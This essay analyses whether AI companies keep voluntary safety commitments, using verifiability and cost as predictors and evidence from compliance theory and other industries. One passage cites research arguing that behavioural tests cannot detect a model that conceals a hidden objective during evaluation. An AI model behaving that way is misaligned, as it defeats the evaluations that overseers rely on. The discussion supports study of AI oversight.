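# Verifiability and Cost as Predictors of Which AI Safety Commitments Are Kept

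## What AI developers have promised and how a promise can be checked

An AI safety commitment is a public statement by an AI company that it will do something, or refrain from something, for the sake of safety, whether or not a law requires it. The large developers have made many commitments since 2023. Some are modest, such as a promise to publish a report with each new model, but a number of companies have also made the drastic promise to stop building a model altogether if it becomes too dangerous and they cannot make it safe. Companies carried out some of their promises within months, carried out others late or half-heartedly, and rewrote a few before they had to act on them.

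Two properties of a promise may help predict whether a company will keep it. One is verifiability, meaning how well someone outside the company can tell whether the promise was kept. The other is cost, meaning the money, time, revenue or freedom of action that the company gives up by keeping it. Put crudely, the suspicion is that companies keep the promises that are low-cost and easy to check, and neglect the rest.

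### Three families of promise

The oldest set of commitments dates from July 2023, when seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) lists the commitments. The companies promise to attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), with help from outside experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also promise to protect the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that a thief could copy and run), reward outsiders who report flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. The remaining commitments are to publish a report on every significant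 new model, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

The scope was narrower than the list suggests. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful than any then on the market, so a company slightly behind the leaders could release a new model without having to report on it. The September version instead used the company's own best model as the point of comparison. The signatories intended the promises to last until regulation on the same matters came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores sixteen signatories, notes that nobody set up a way to monitor the promises in the meantime.

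The second family comes from the AI summit in Seoul. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to a set of Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists them, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates alongside the American firms. Others joined later, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the total at twenty. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, has a copy of the text under *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The framework would set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would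 be intolerable unless the company reduced them. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would, "in the extreme", neither develop nor deploy the model. The companies also reserved the right to change their approach, provided they published the change and their reasons.

Those frameworks make up the third family. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on dangerous capabilities. Anthropic had its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI its Preparedness Framework, before Seoul. A typical framework uses if-then rules. If tests show that a model could, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon, the company must either have certain safeguards in place or stop. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared three policies in an early study, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and all three included conditions for halting development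 and deployment. According to *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least twelve companies had frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year.

A framework may bind its company only loosely. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score was 34% and the median was 18%. Most companies hedged their most important promises, including the promise to pause, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate".

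The three families overlap. The Seoul signatories also affirmed a list of best practices that repeats the White House commitments almost item by item, and several companies then wrote the same commitments into their frameworks. Tallying documents would therefore count one promise several times, so the record should count each act a company promised only once.

### How far an outsider can see

Verifiability comes in degrees, and three steps are enough to sort the promises without false precision.

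1. *Public.* A stranger with a web browser and an ordinary account can settle whether the company kept the promise. The report on a new model is on the company's website or it isn't.
2. *Restricted.* Only someone with privileged access can settle it: an outside evaluator whom the company lets in, a regulator who can demand documents, or an employee whose ordinary work would show her a breach and who is free to report it.
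3. *Hidden.* Nobody outside the company can tell.

Testing before release is a fair example of the middle step. Four developers agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit to open their systems to testing before deployment. Only the developers and the UK's AI Safety Institute knew at first hand whether this was happening. The public learned some of it in April 2024, when Politico reported that three of the four had not yet given the institute the agreed access (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

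A promise's place on the scale depends on who could observe the promised act itself, regardless of the company's own account of it. For example, anyone can read what a company publishes about its red-teaming, but Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* (2024) that outsiders know neither the results nor exactly what the companies test for. The promise to report on red-teaming is therefore public, while the promise to do it thoroughly is restricted. A promise with several parts may need more than one place on the scale.

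A second sensible rule is to classify promises by what outsiders can routinely check, ignoring lucky disclosures. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) uses the same convention for how much of an AI model outside verifiers can see, counting only the access that evaluators routinely obtain and leaving out special one-off arrangements. A leak to a newspaper reveals one breach, but it does not move a whole class of promises up from hidden to restricted.

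When outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept a promise, the reason is usually that the company has not given them access, which it could do at any time. In other cases no current method could settle the question, so an inspector could do little even with full access. A promise to release only models without hidden objectives is an example. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot show that such a promise has been kept, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that has none. Checking would require examining the model's internal workings, and they concede that the techniques for doing so are not yet mature.

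Vague wording is a separate obstacle to checking a promise. The White House signatories promised to reward outsiders who report weaknesses in their systems. A year later Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked the companies' safety work for the site AI Lab Watch, told Transformer that the wording was so loose that a scheme could exclude many problems with models and still arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta had schemes that left out jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Everyone can see what the companies did, but people still disagree about whether they kept the promise. Reading the promise loosely gives the companies too much credit, but it is safer than recording breaches they could fairly dispute, as long as the record also notes that the reading was loose.

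The Seoul text contains a rough version of the same three steps. The signatories promise public transparency about how they carry out their commitments, except where it would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share the withheld information with "trusted actors", such as their home governments, "as appropriate". Each company decides what falls under the exception, so the companies have considerable control over how verifiable their own promises are.

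### What keeping a promise costs

Cost also has three levels. Low-cost promises, such as writing a report or offering a prize to people who find flaws, take staff time and modest sums. Medium-cost promises delay a product or expose a company's secrets to someone else. Testing by outsiders before release does both. High-cost promises reduce a company's revenue or its lead over competitors, because the company has to withhold something it could sell or stop work that its rivals continue.

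The rule is to compare the most expensive thing the promise requires when it applies with what the company would have done anyway.

The phrase "on the day it bites" accounts for conditional promises. A pause commitment, for example, is a promise to stop training or release if a model reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards. It costs the company nothing until a model reaches that threshold, and then it may cost a year's flagship product. Grading the promise by its cost before then would rank it alongside a promise to write a report.

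A commitment's depth is how far it requires a company to depart from what it would have done anyway. Some of the White House commitments are shallow. Signatories promised to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business", which a sensible business would do without being asked. The eighth commitment, to build advanced AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, comes close to describing what the companies sell. Keeping such promises is hardly evidence of anything. Depth also differs between companies. A promise to mark AI-generated images requires nothing of a signatory that has no image generator, and Wang and colleagues found that many signatories had none.

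Companies do not publish what each promise costs them, so placing a promise on the cost scale is a judgement, and people will sometimes disagree. Coarse steps reduce the disagreement, because even people who differ on whether an outside test takes a company two weeks or six will usually agree that it costs more than a web page.

### Five outcomes and four corners

Every commitment that has fallen due receives one of five outcomes. It is *kept* if the company did what it promised by the promised time, *late* if the company did it afterwards, and *breached* if the company has not done it. It is *revised* if the company rewrote the promise before or instead of breaking it, and *unverifiable* if the available evidence is not enough to tell which of these happened. A commitment that has not fallen due, such as a pause commitment whose threshold no model has reached, has no outcome yet and does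 not count as kept.

Revision needs its own category because it is the easiest way out of a promise and does not break it. Stelling and colleagues describe a case that comes close, though it involves a draft, which is not quite a promise. The draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose results on tests of hacking ability exceeded those thresholds, and in August it published a final version without them. Companies may have good reasons to change a policy in a young field, so a revision counts as erosion only if the new text demands less than the old one. Even that can be hard to establish. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks that had grown weaker with no clear justification, and they note that without a log of changes an observer cannot easily distinguish honest adaptation from retreat.

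The two three-step scales form a grid of nine cells. The four corner cells are the clearest cases, and each has an example among the promises above.

| | Cheap (staff time) | Costly (lost revenue or a lost lead) |
|---|---|---|
| **Public** | Publish a report on each significant new model (White House, sixth commitment) | Do not deploy a model that exceeds a published, measurable danger threshold (Seoul) |
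| **Hidden** | Run a programme to detect insiders who might steal model weights (White House, third commitment) | Do not go on developing such a model inside the company (Seoul) |

The right-hand column splits one sentence of the Seoul text into two promises, one about releasing a model and one about training it further. A release is public, and if the company's threshold is a number and outsiders can run the test, they can also work out whether the model should have been withheld. If the threshold is vague or only the company can run the test, the promise about release ranks lower on the scale. Outsiders can't see further training inside the company as they can a release. The detection programme is in the lower left corner because it would catch few thieves if anyone could inspect it.

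Nobody seems to have published this two-way sorting before, though the search for earlier versions was brief. Both the sorting and the placement of each promise are this reference's own. The closest related work is *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which proposes three criteria for judging how far a company will adhere to its framework. One of them, feasibility, is close to cost because it covers how difficult the commitments are to meet and whether the company has set aside enough resources. But the rubric grades whole frameworks and does not forecast which individual promises will be kept. Seth and Sankarapu use a five-level scale of access, from watching a model's behaviour up to access embedded in the state, and define an "audit gap" between the access that a rule presupposes and the access that verifiers have. However, they study claims about models rather than promises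 by companies.

Cost here means the cost of keeping a promise. It is easy to confuse with the cost of breaking one, but a promise can be high on one and low on the other. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has applied the idea of costly signals to AI, where the cost is that of breaking a promise. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* describes these signals as pledges or actions for which the sender will pay a political, reputational or monetary price if they back down. One of the four kinds that CSET distinguishes, "tying hands", includes public commitments to test AI models.

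### A hypothesis that could fail

Among commitments that have fallen due, companies will have kept most of those that outsiders can check and that require little sacrifice. They will have broken or weakened most of those that outsiders can't check or that reduce their revenue or their lead over competitors. For promises outsiders can't check, this prediction is about what the companies did, whether or not anyone saw it.

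Several findings would count against the hypothesis. The clearest would be a series of broken promises that were easy to keep and easy for the public to check, such as promises to publish frameworks or report on new models. A promise kept late would count mildly against it, since the company did what it promised but the public's ability to check did not make it punctual. The hypothesis would also be weakened if a company held back a finished model because it had promised to, and lost money as a result, especially if nobody would have noticed a breach.

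Verifiability and cost can fail separately as predictors. If companies keep low-cost hidden promises as reliably as low-cost public ones, verifiability has no predictive value. If they keep high-cost public promises as reliably as low-cost public ones, cost has none. An outcome that can't be verified doesn't count for or against the hypothesis. If silence about a hidden promise were taken as a sign that the company had let it lapse, no evidence could count against the hypothesis.

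Grading can also become circular, because someone who knows that a company broke a promise will be inclined to conclude that the promise was costly to keep. Graders can avoid this by judging each promise from its text and the company's situation at the time, before looking at the outcome. This is difficult because many of the outcomes are well known.

Expensive promises also tend to be harder to check, because companies write them in the loosest language, as Stelling and colleagues found with pausing. When a company weakens such a promise, it is hard to tell whether the expense or the vagueness was responsible. The cases are also too few and too closely related to support a statistical test, since they consist of a few dozen promises by the same handful of companies, several of them copied from one document to the next, but they can still show whether there is a pattern.

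### Breaches that nobody sees

The worst problem for any such comparison is that a company can break a hidden promise without anyone finding out. Suppose companies make ten public promises and ten hidden ones. They break three of the public promises and six of the hidden ones, and outsiders discover all three public breaches but only one hidden breach. Hidden promises then look more reliable on the record, even though companies broke them twice as often. The number of recorded breaches is the true number multiplied by the chance of detection, and nobody knows that chance for hidden promises. If outsiders cannot confirm that any of the hidden promises were kept, the record shows only that companies broke between one and ten of them.

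Leaks do not solve this problem, because people leak selectively. In 2024 an OpenAI employee told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. Transformer reports that the internal tests took a single week. People don't contact newspapers to report that safety tests took as long as they should have, so broken promises will be heavily over-represented among the hidden ones that come to light. The rate of breach among leaked cases is therefore as poor a guide as the rate in the official record, but it is too high rather than too low.

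Scores based on disclosure have a different flaw. Wang and colleagues gave a company one point for each part of a commitment that its own published documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. They did not use leaks or press reports. A zero can therefore mean either that the company did nothing or that it did the work and published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that only the sixth of the eight commitments required companies to publish such information. A careful company may also have good reason not to publish details of how it secures its model weights.

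Scoring companies on what they disclose is a defensible measure of public accountability, since companies that make promises in public can reasonably explain in public how they keep them. But when outsiders cannot see whether a promise was kept, the score is nearly useless for testing whether verifiability predicts compliance. Such promises will score badly even if every company kept its word, so verifiability will appear to predict compliance. Counting known breaches has the opposite bias and can make these promises look better kept than they are.

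Ratings of the frameworks themselves have a similar weakness. Stelling and colleagues took the companies' documents at face value when grading them. They warn that they may have underrated firms that have strong practices but document little, and overrated firms that promise a great deal but do not follow through. They say outsiders cannot tell the two apart without independent audits.

The effect of cost is therefore easier to test than the effect of verifiability. Researchers can study cost using public promises alone, because a breach is almost certain to be detected whether the promise was cheap or costly to keep. To study verifiability, someone has to inspect companies from the inside, including those that kept their promises. A regulator's audit of every signatory would provide this evidence, but a scandal would not, because it reveals only broken promises.

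## What theories of compliance predict, and how they fared in other industries

Economists, lawyers and sociologists studied why firms and governments obey rules long before AI companies existed. They disagree about how much monitoring matters, and their theories sometimes predict different outcomes for the same promise. Other industries offer evidence that AI still lacks, because researchers could measure what companies in those industries did whether or not a scandal had drawn attention to them.

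### A company's three options

The simplest theory treats obedience as a calculation. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else, on this view, and differ only in their costs and benefits. Becker writes the expected value of an offence as

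EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment in money terms, and U is the value the offender places on a given income. A rise in either p or f makes the offence less attractive.

The model carries over to safety promises with one addition. A burglar can't amend the law against burglary, but a company can usually amend its own promise. If it keeps the promise, it bears a cost C and gains some private benefit b, such as the goodwill of customers. If it breaks the promise quietly, it loses nothing unless outsiders notice, which happens with probability q and costs it L in reputation, staff, sales or trouble with regulators. If it rewrites the promise openly, it suffers a loss R, mostly from bad press and disappointed employees. A company that cares only about these sums will keep its promise when

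C − b ≤ min(qL, R)

A company keeps a promise only if the net cost of keeping it is no higher than either the expected loss from a quiet breach or the loss from an open rewrite. Otherwise, the company breaches or rewrites the promise, whichever loses it less.

Three examples show how the rule works. The figures are illustrative, in millions of dollars, and do not estimate any real company's costs.

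| Promise | Net cost of keeping it (C − b) | Expected loss from a quiet breach (qL) | Loss from rewriting it (R) | Cheapest option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a system card | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 | 5 | Keep |
| Reserve computing power for safety research | 500 − 100 = 400 | 0.1 × 300 = 30 | 150 | Breach |
| Pause at a danger threshold | 2,000 − 200 = 1,800 | 0.9 × 1,500 = 1,350 | 300 | Rewrite |

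A system card is the report on a model's capabilities, limits and safety tests that a developer publishes with the model. Writing it takes some staff time, but customers want part of the content anyway and people would notice if it were missing, so the company publishes it. The pledge of computing power resembles one that OpenAI made in 2023. The company could use the same computers to train or run products, and outsiders cannot see how it uses them. It would therefore lose much less by quietly breaking the pledge than by keeping it, and less than by admitting to a change of plan. With the pause pledge, the company would lose a lot whether it kept the pledge or broke it, since it can hardly release a flagship model in secret. It would lose the least by rewriting the policy beforehand.

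In the computing-power example, better monitoring alone can't make the company keep its pledge. Suppose an auditor raises the chance of detection, q, from 10% to 100%. A breach now costs 300, so the company rewrites the pledge for 150 instead. It would have switched as soon as q passed R/L, which is 50% here. Keeping the pledge still costs 400, more than either alternative. The auditor has only led the company to abandon the pledge openly rather than secretly. For the company to keep it, someone would also have to make rewriting more expensive or make the pledge cheaper to keep.

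So the rule matches the two-factor hypothesis at the extremes but is more specific. It predicts that companies won't keep costly promises whether or not outsiders can check them, and that verifiability will determine whether they breach those promises or revise them. The rule also differs on some promises that outsiders can't check. It predicts that a company will keep them if doing so benefits the company more than it costs, as guarding model weights against thieves probably does.

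A company that is indifferent to risk treats a 10% chance of losing $300 the same as a certain loss of $30. Becker showed that for people who enjoy risk, raising the probability of punishment deters more than raising its severity by the same percentage, and that the opposite holds for people who dislike risk. He cites estimates for seven serious US crimes in which probability usually had the larger effect. Nobody has measured how much risk AI executives tolerate, but people who bet billions on a technology are probably not unusually cautious. If they resemble Becker's offenders, a higher chance of detection would deter them more than a proportionally larger penalty.

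The loss L may also be smaller than the harm a breach does. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that when an industry fails to regulate itself, the harm often falls on the whole industry, not just the firm responsible. If one AI developer breaks a promise, the public may trust all of them less. That developer bears only part of the damage, so it will take more risks with the industry's reputation than its competitors would like.

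One weakness of the rule is that nobody outside a company knows L or R. As with cost, an analyst has to rank these losses before looking at the outcome.

### If companies mean to keep their promises

In *On Compliance* (1993), by contrast, the American lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that most treaty failures happen because the text is ambiguous, a government lacks the money or expertise to do what it promised, or the promised changes take longer than expected. States negotiate the treaties they sign, so they rarely accept terms they intend to ignore. Recalculating the advantages of every treaty each time it applied would also take a government a lot of work. Chayes and Chayes thought the sensible response was usually to clarify the rule and help the government comply, since sanctions are costly and states seldom use them.

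This account is somewhat persuasive for AI, because companies write many of their own promises and the science of testing for dangerous capabilities is young. A company could honestly promise to test for a danger and then discover that no good test exists. If Chayes and Chayes are right, failures will cluster around vague wording and difficult technical work, even when a promise costs little and is easy to check, and companies will tend to deliver late rather than give up. Companies will also keep precise promises that are well within their means, even when those promises are expensive and hard to check, whereas the two-factor hypothesis predicts the worst results for such promises. A pledge to spend a stated share of a company's own computing power on safety research is a nearly ideal test of this disagreement. Lack of capacity is also a weak explanation when the richest developers fail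 to publish a promised document.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite assumed that companies have mixed motives. Punishing at once will antagonise managers who wanted to do the right thing, but managers who did not will take advantage of a regulator that only persuades. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommended a pyramid of responses, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and, if the company does not cooperate, moves up to warnings, fines, criminal charges and finally the loss of a licence. Persuasion works better when both sides know that the regulator can go further, so a regulator with severe powers should rarely need to use them.

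The decision rule can represent a credible threat of escalation as a larger L, but it is inconsistent with the claim that a heavy penalty imposed too early makes companies comply less. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect companies to keep a costly promise if a regulator can escalate when they break it, even if the regulator never fines anyone. They would be pessimistic about promises backed only by persuasion, as the voluntary AI commitments were when companies made them.

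Other scholars give a larger role to norms, which can influence firms even when no outsider is watching. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe how a voluntary programme might work without formal penalties. Executives can shame a laggard in a closed meeting, members can come to see a new practice as normal, and firms can learn from one another how to do it well. The argument is, if anything, stronger for AI companies. Many people who work on safety took the job because they think the technology is dangerous. A published promise helps them in internal arguments, because they can cite it when a manager wants to skip a test.

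If companies keep promises mainly because of norms, they will keep even hidden and costly ones while the people who care about those promises remain influential, and drop them when those people leave. Outcomes will also vary more between companies than between types of promise. The two-factor hypothesis predicts the opposite, that a given type of promise will fare similarly at every company. One could add employees' convictions to the private benefit b, but if any motive can be added after the fact, no outcome could disprove the hypothesis.

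### Promises that ask for little

Chayes and Chayes had considerable evidence for their view, because states comply with most treaties most of the time, and punishment is rare. In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted the observation but rejected the conclusion. They argued that compliance is high because most treaties are shallow and require states to do little more than they would have done without a treaty. Under a deep agreement, each party gains more by cheating while the others comply, so the agreement needs a stronger threat of punishment to hold. A long record of compliance without enforcement may show only that governments avoided the difficult subjects.

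The decision rule gives the same result. If C − b is zero or less, the company keeps its promise even when it would face no penalty for breaking it. So when a company keeps a public promise that was easy to keep, that is weak evidence that publicity had any effect. The informative cases are promises that place a noticeable but not enormous burden on the company, such as publishing unflattering test results by a fixed date.

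Counting kept promises can even rank companies in the wrong order. Suppose one developer makes ten promises that all describe what it already does, and keeps every one. A competitor also makes ten, four of which would require real changes, and breaks three. The first developer scores 100% and the second 70%, although only the second has changed its conduct because of a promise. Anyone comparing them needs to judge the depth of each promise, meaning how much change it requires, before counting how many were kept.

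Depth is hard to judge, however, because nobody can observe what a company would have done without the promise. Depth also changes over time. A company may promise to publish its safety test results when they are flattering and publishing them is no sacrifice. If the results are embarrassing two years later, the same promise has become deep. Shallow promises can therefore be worth having, even though keeping them proves little at first.

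In *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, Rosenstock (2023) asks when a company's statements and actions are good evidence that it behaves well. The factors she lists include cost and "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send a signal without doing what it implies. She describes a similar dilemma about cost, since a company can send a low-cost signal without changing much, but a high-cost one might be incompatible with competitive success. This is probably the closest earlier statement of the two factors, though Rosenstock lists them among many others and does not use them to predict which promises companies will keep.

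Public lists of broken promises may also discourage developers from making precise ones. A company is listed if it breaks a precise promise, but not if it never made one. Developers can anticipate this, so the harsher the shaming, the more reason they have to say "we aim to" or to say nothing. Breaches may then fall only because developers make fewer meaningful promises.

One remedy is to score companies against a list of what they ought to do, whether or not they have promised it. For each item, a company gets the highest mark for doing it, a lower one for promising it and failing, and the lowest for never having promised it. This removes most of the advantage of making no promises. But someone has to decide what belongs on the list, which is harder than holding companies to their own words.

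### Promises that depend on rivals

Part of the cost of a deep promise comes from competition, because a developer that stops to make a model safe loses its lead only if its competitors carry on. AI Lab Watch has suggested that companies make conditional commitments to measures that would be good for all leading developers to adopt but costly and ineffective for one to adopt alone. Each company would promise to act once it had assurance that all the others would too, and would explain what could give it that assurance. The condition reduces C because no company has to stop alone. It also makes verifiability matter more, since each company has to check on the others.

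Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied a mathematical version of the problem. Two developers race towards a large prize. In each round a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move s times as fast. Skipping them brings a probability r of a disaster that wipes out the careless developer's gains. When the prize is large enough to outweigh everything else, two careful developers do better than two careless ones if

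(1 − r)s < 1

That condition alone is not enough to make developers careful. A careless developer beats a careful one to the finish and takes the whole prize, unless disaster strikes. If a developer thinks its competitor is equally likely to be careful or careless, caution is the better choice only if

3(1 − r)s < 1

Suppose two developers are racing, and skipping precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast. Both would be better off if they both took precautions whenever the risk of disaster is above 33%, but the race gives each a reason to skip them until the risk reaches about 78%.

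Han and colleagues then let the developers commit to safety before the race, on condition that both agree. If a developer commits and then cheats, its competitor or an outside institution can punish it by slowing it down. A developer that refuses to commit goes unpunished. In the simulations, this arrangement made developers considerably safer than punishment alone did in the range where the incentives conflict. It also avoided suppressing risk-taking when speed was good for society.

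These results support voluntary commitments only under two generous assumptions: that each developer can see whether the other took precautions, and that someone can slow down a developer that cheats. The first assumption usually fails for promises about what happens inside an AI company. The second is doubtful even for public promises, since a developer can criticise a rival that breaks its word but has no obvious way to slow it down.

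### When effort moves to what outsiders can see

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how rewarding one task can lead workers to neglect another. If a school pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores, teachers have reason to spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure. When an employer can measure only some of a worker's tasks, a fixed salary may work better than a bonus for the measurable ones.

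Suppose a company has twelve months of a researcher's time to divide between public safety reports and internal safety tests. The value of each activity to the company grows with the square root of the time spent on it, so each extra month adds less than the one before. If both activities are equally valuable, the company spends six months on each. Campaigners then start ranking companies by their reports, which doubles the value of reporting. The company now does best by spending 9.6 months on reporting and 2.4 on testing, a ratio of four to one. It has become more transparent, but it does 60% less testing, which is presumably what the campaigners wanted to know about.

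Holmström and Milgrom's argument goes further than the two-factor hypothesis, which predicts only that companies will keep hidden promises less often than public ones. Their argument implies that pressure to keep the public promises can itself cause companies to neglect the hidden ones. If so, internal safety work should decline as outside scoring becomes more influential, even if nothing else about that work changes.

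The size of the effect depends on whether the tasks compete for the same resources. A company that responds to the rankings by hiring more staff does not have to cut its testing. Some visible tasks also require the hidden ones, since it is hard to write a detailed report on safety tests without running them. A vague report is easier to write without testing, which is a reason to ask for reports that include specific results.

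### The chemical industry after Bhopal

The best-known study of a voluntary safety programme, by King and Lenox, concerns American chemical companies. The industry was deeply unpopular in the 1980s, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 its main trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, started Responsible Care and required every member to join. The programme's six codes required more than 100 management practices but no particular results. For instance, a company had to keep reducing its waste but chose its own targets, and King and Lenox remark that it could have complied by using less office paper.

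Each member assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and by the time of the study the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

From 1987, American factories had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used these reports to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms until 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, compared each facility with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry, and asked whether firms in Responsible Care improved faster than the rest.

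In the simpler analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members by 0.045 points a year, where the standard deviation of firms' annual changes was about 0.4 points. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between firms, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That estimate relies on only the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress on pollution, and weak evidence that it slowed them down.

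A comparison with the years before the programme supports the same conclusion. After 1990, the annual rate at which non-members cut their emissions rose by about eleven percentage points, while the rate for members rose by only about two. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a reader who looked only at the totals could easily have credited Responsible Care with a decline to which its members contributed little.

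King and Lenox also found that firms polluting more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. They suggest that membership helped these firms hide their poor records by making them look like everyone else to outsiders. Another possible explanation is that members reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, and so looked dirtier by comparison.

Joining Responsible Care was public and cost little, while the work it required cost more and only the company itself checked it. Companies joined, and the work seems to have made little difference to their emissions, which fits the two-factor hypothesis. But every member had the same weak monitoring and the same lack of penalties, so the study cannot show which of these caused the result, or how much the cost of the work mattered.

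The emissions data were public throughout, but a fair comparison required researchers who could match thousands of records from separate databases, weight the chemicals and adjust for plant size. A promise can be verifiable in principle and still go unchecked because nobody has done the analysis.

In 2002 a defender of Responsible Care told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*) that a new management system had replaced the programme's old codes and that a compulsory security programme now included third-party checks. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that, according to a federal report, the research directly helped to improve the programme. He adds that successful programmes tend to rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checks.

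### Inspectors, auditors and customers

Responsible Care shows what can happen when nobody checks whether companies keep their commitments, but not whether checking would have helped. Short and Toffel (2010) come closer to answering that in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, which examined when American industrial facilities that had committed to regulating themselves went on to improve. The facilities were subject to the Clean Air Act, and the study covered 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions.

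The finding about surveillance supports the deterrence model. The finding about threats fits that model badly, since a threat should make the consequences of a breach worse. It fits better with Ayres and Braithwaite and with theories of norms, because a company that volunteers may believe in the commitment, while one that signs under threat may only want the threat to go away. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on such motives but cannot replace conventional enforcement.

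They also found that facilities with a poor record of compliance were much less likely to carry out their commitments. The two-factor hypothesis leaves out a company's history. If the same holds for AI, which company made a commitment could be as useful as the kind of commitment in predicting whether it will be kept.

Customers, as well as regulators, can monitor compliance. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, studied firms in China that were certified to management standards from the International Organization for Standardization. Even among these certified firms, the degree of compliance varied with customers' preferences, how closely customers monitored the firms, and the penalties the firms expected from customers. It also varied with the firms' capabilities, as Chayes and Chayes would have predicted.

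An inspection is only useful if the inspector tells the truth. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment that tested the effect of making auditors independent of their clients. For some plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. The remaining plants kept the old system.

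Under the old system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were typically higher. Auditors working under the new rules reported more truthfully and wrongly passed far fewer plants. The plants they audited then polluted less. Because plants were randomly assigned to the new system, the study is better evidence of cause and effect than the comparisons of chemical firms or Clean Air Act facilities.

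An AI developer's promise does not become verifiable just because an outsider is present. An outside evaluator whom the developer selects, pays and can decline to invite back is in much the same position as the auditors under Gujarat's old system. But Duflo and colleagues changed several of the auditors' incentives at once, so their main results do not show how much of the effect came from who paid the auditors and how much from the repeat measurements.

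A 1996 change to American law required water suppliers to give their customers an annual report that included any violations of drinking-water standards. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008), Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead followed 517 water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Only the larger systems had to mail the report directly to customers, which allowed a comparison with smaller ones. They estimated that mailing the reports reduced total violations at the larger systems by 30% to 44%, and the more serious health violations by 40% to 57%.

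The drinking water rules already existed and regulators already knew about the violations, but customers now received the information without having to look for it. The result suggests that organizations are more likely to keep a promise when news of a breach is delivered to people's homes than when people must search a website to find it. It is also slight evidence against the concern that disclosure diverts effort from what matters, since serious violations fell at least as much as the rest. But the reports covered serious violations too, and Holmström and Milgrom's concern is with work that no report covers.

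These studies give much stronger evidence for verifiability than for cost as a predictor of which promises are kept. They compare firms under closer and looser observation, but none tests whether more expensive promises were broken more often, so the cost half of the hypothesis depends mainly on theory.

### What a handful of AI companies changes

AI lacks several features of the older cases. King and Lenox had thousands of facilities that reported the same quantities every year. They warn that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, because few others have such detailed public reporting. AI has no common unit comparable to a pound of toxic emissions. A promise to pause may apply only once in a company's history, if at all, and one case is not enough to estimate how often the company keeps such promises.

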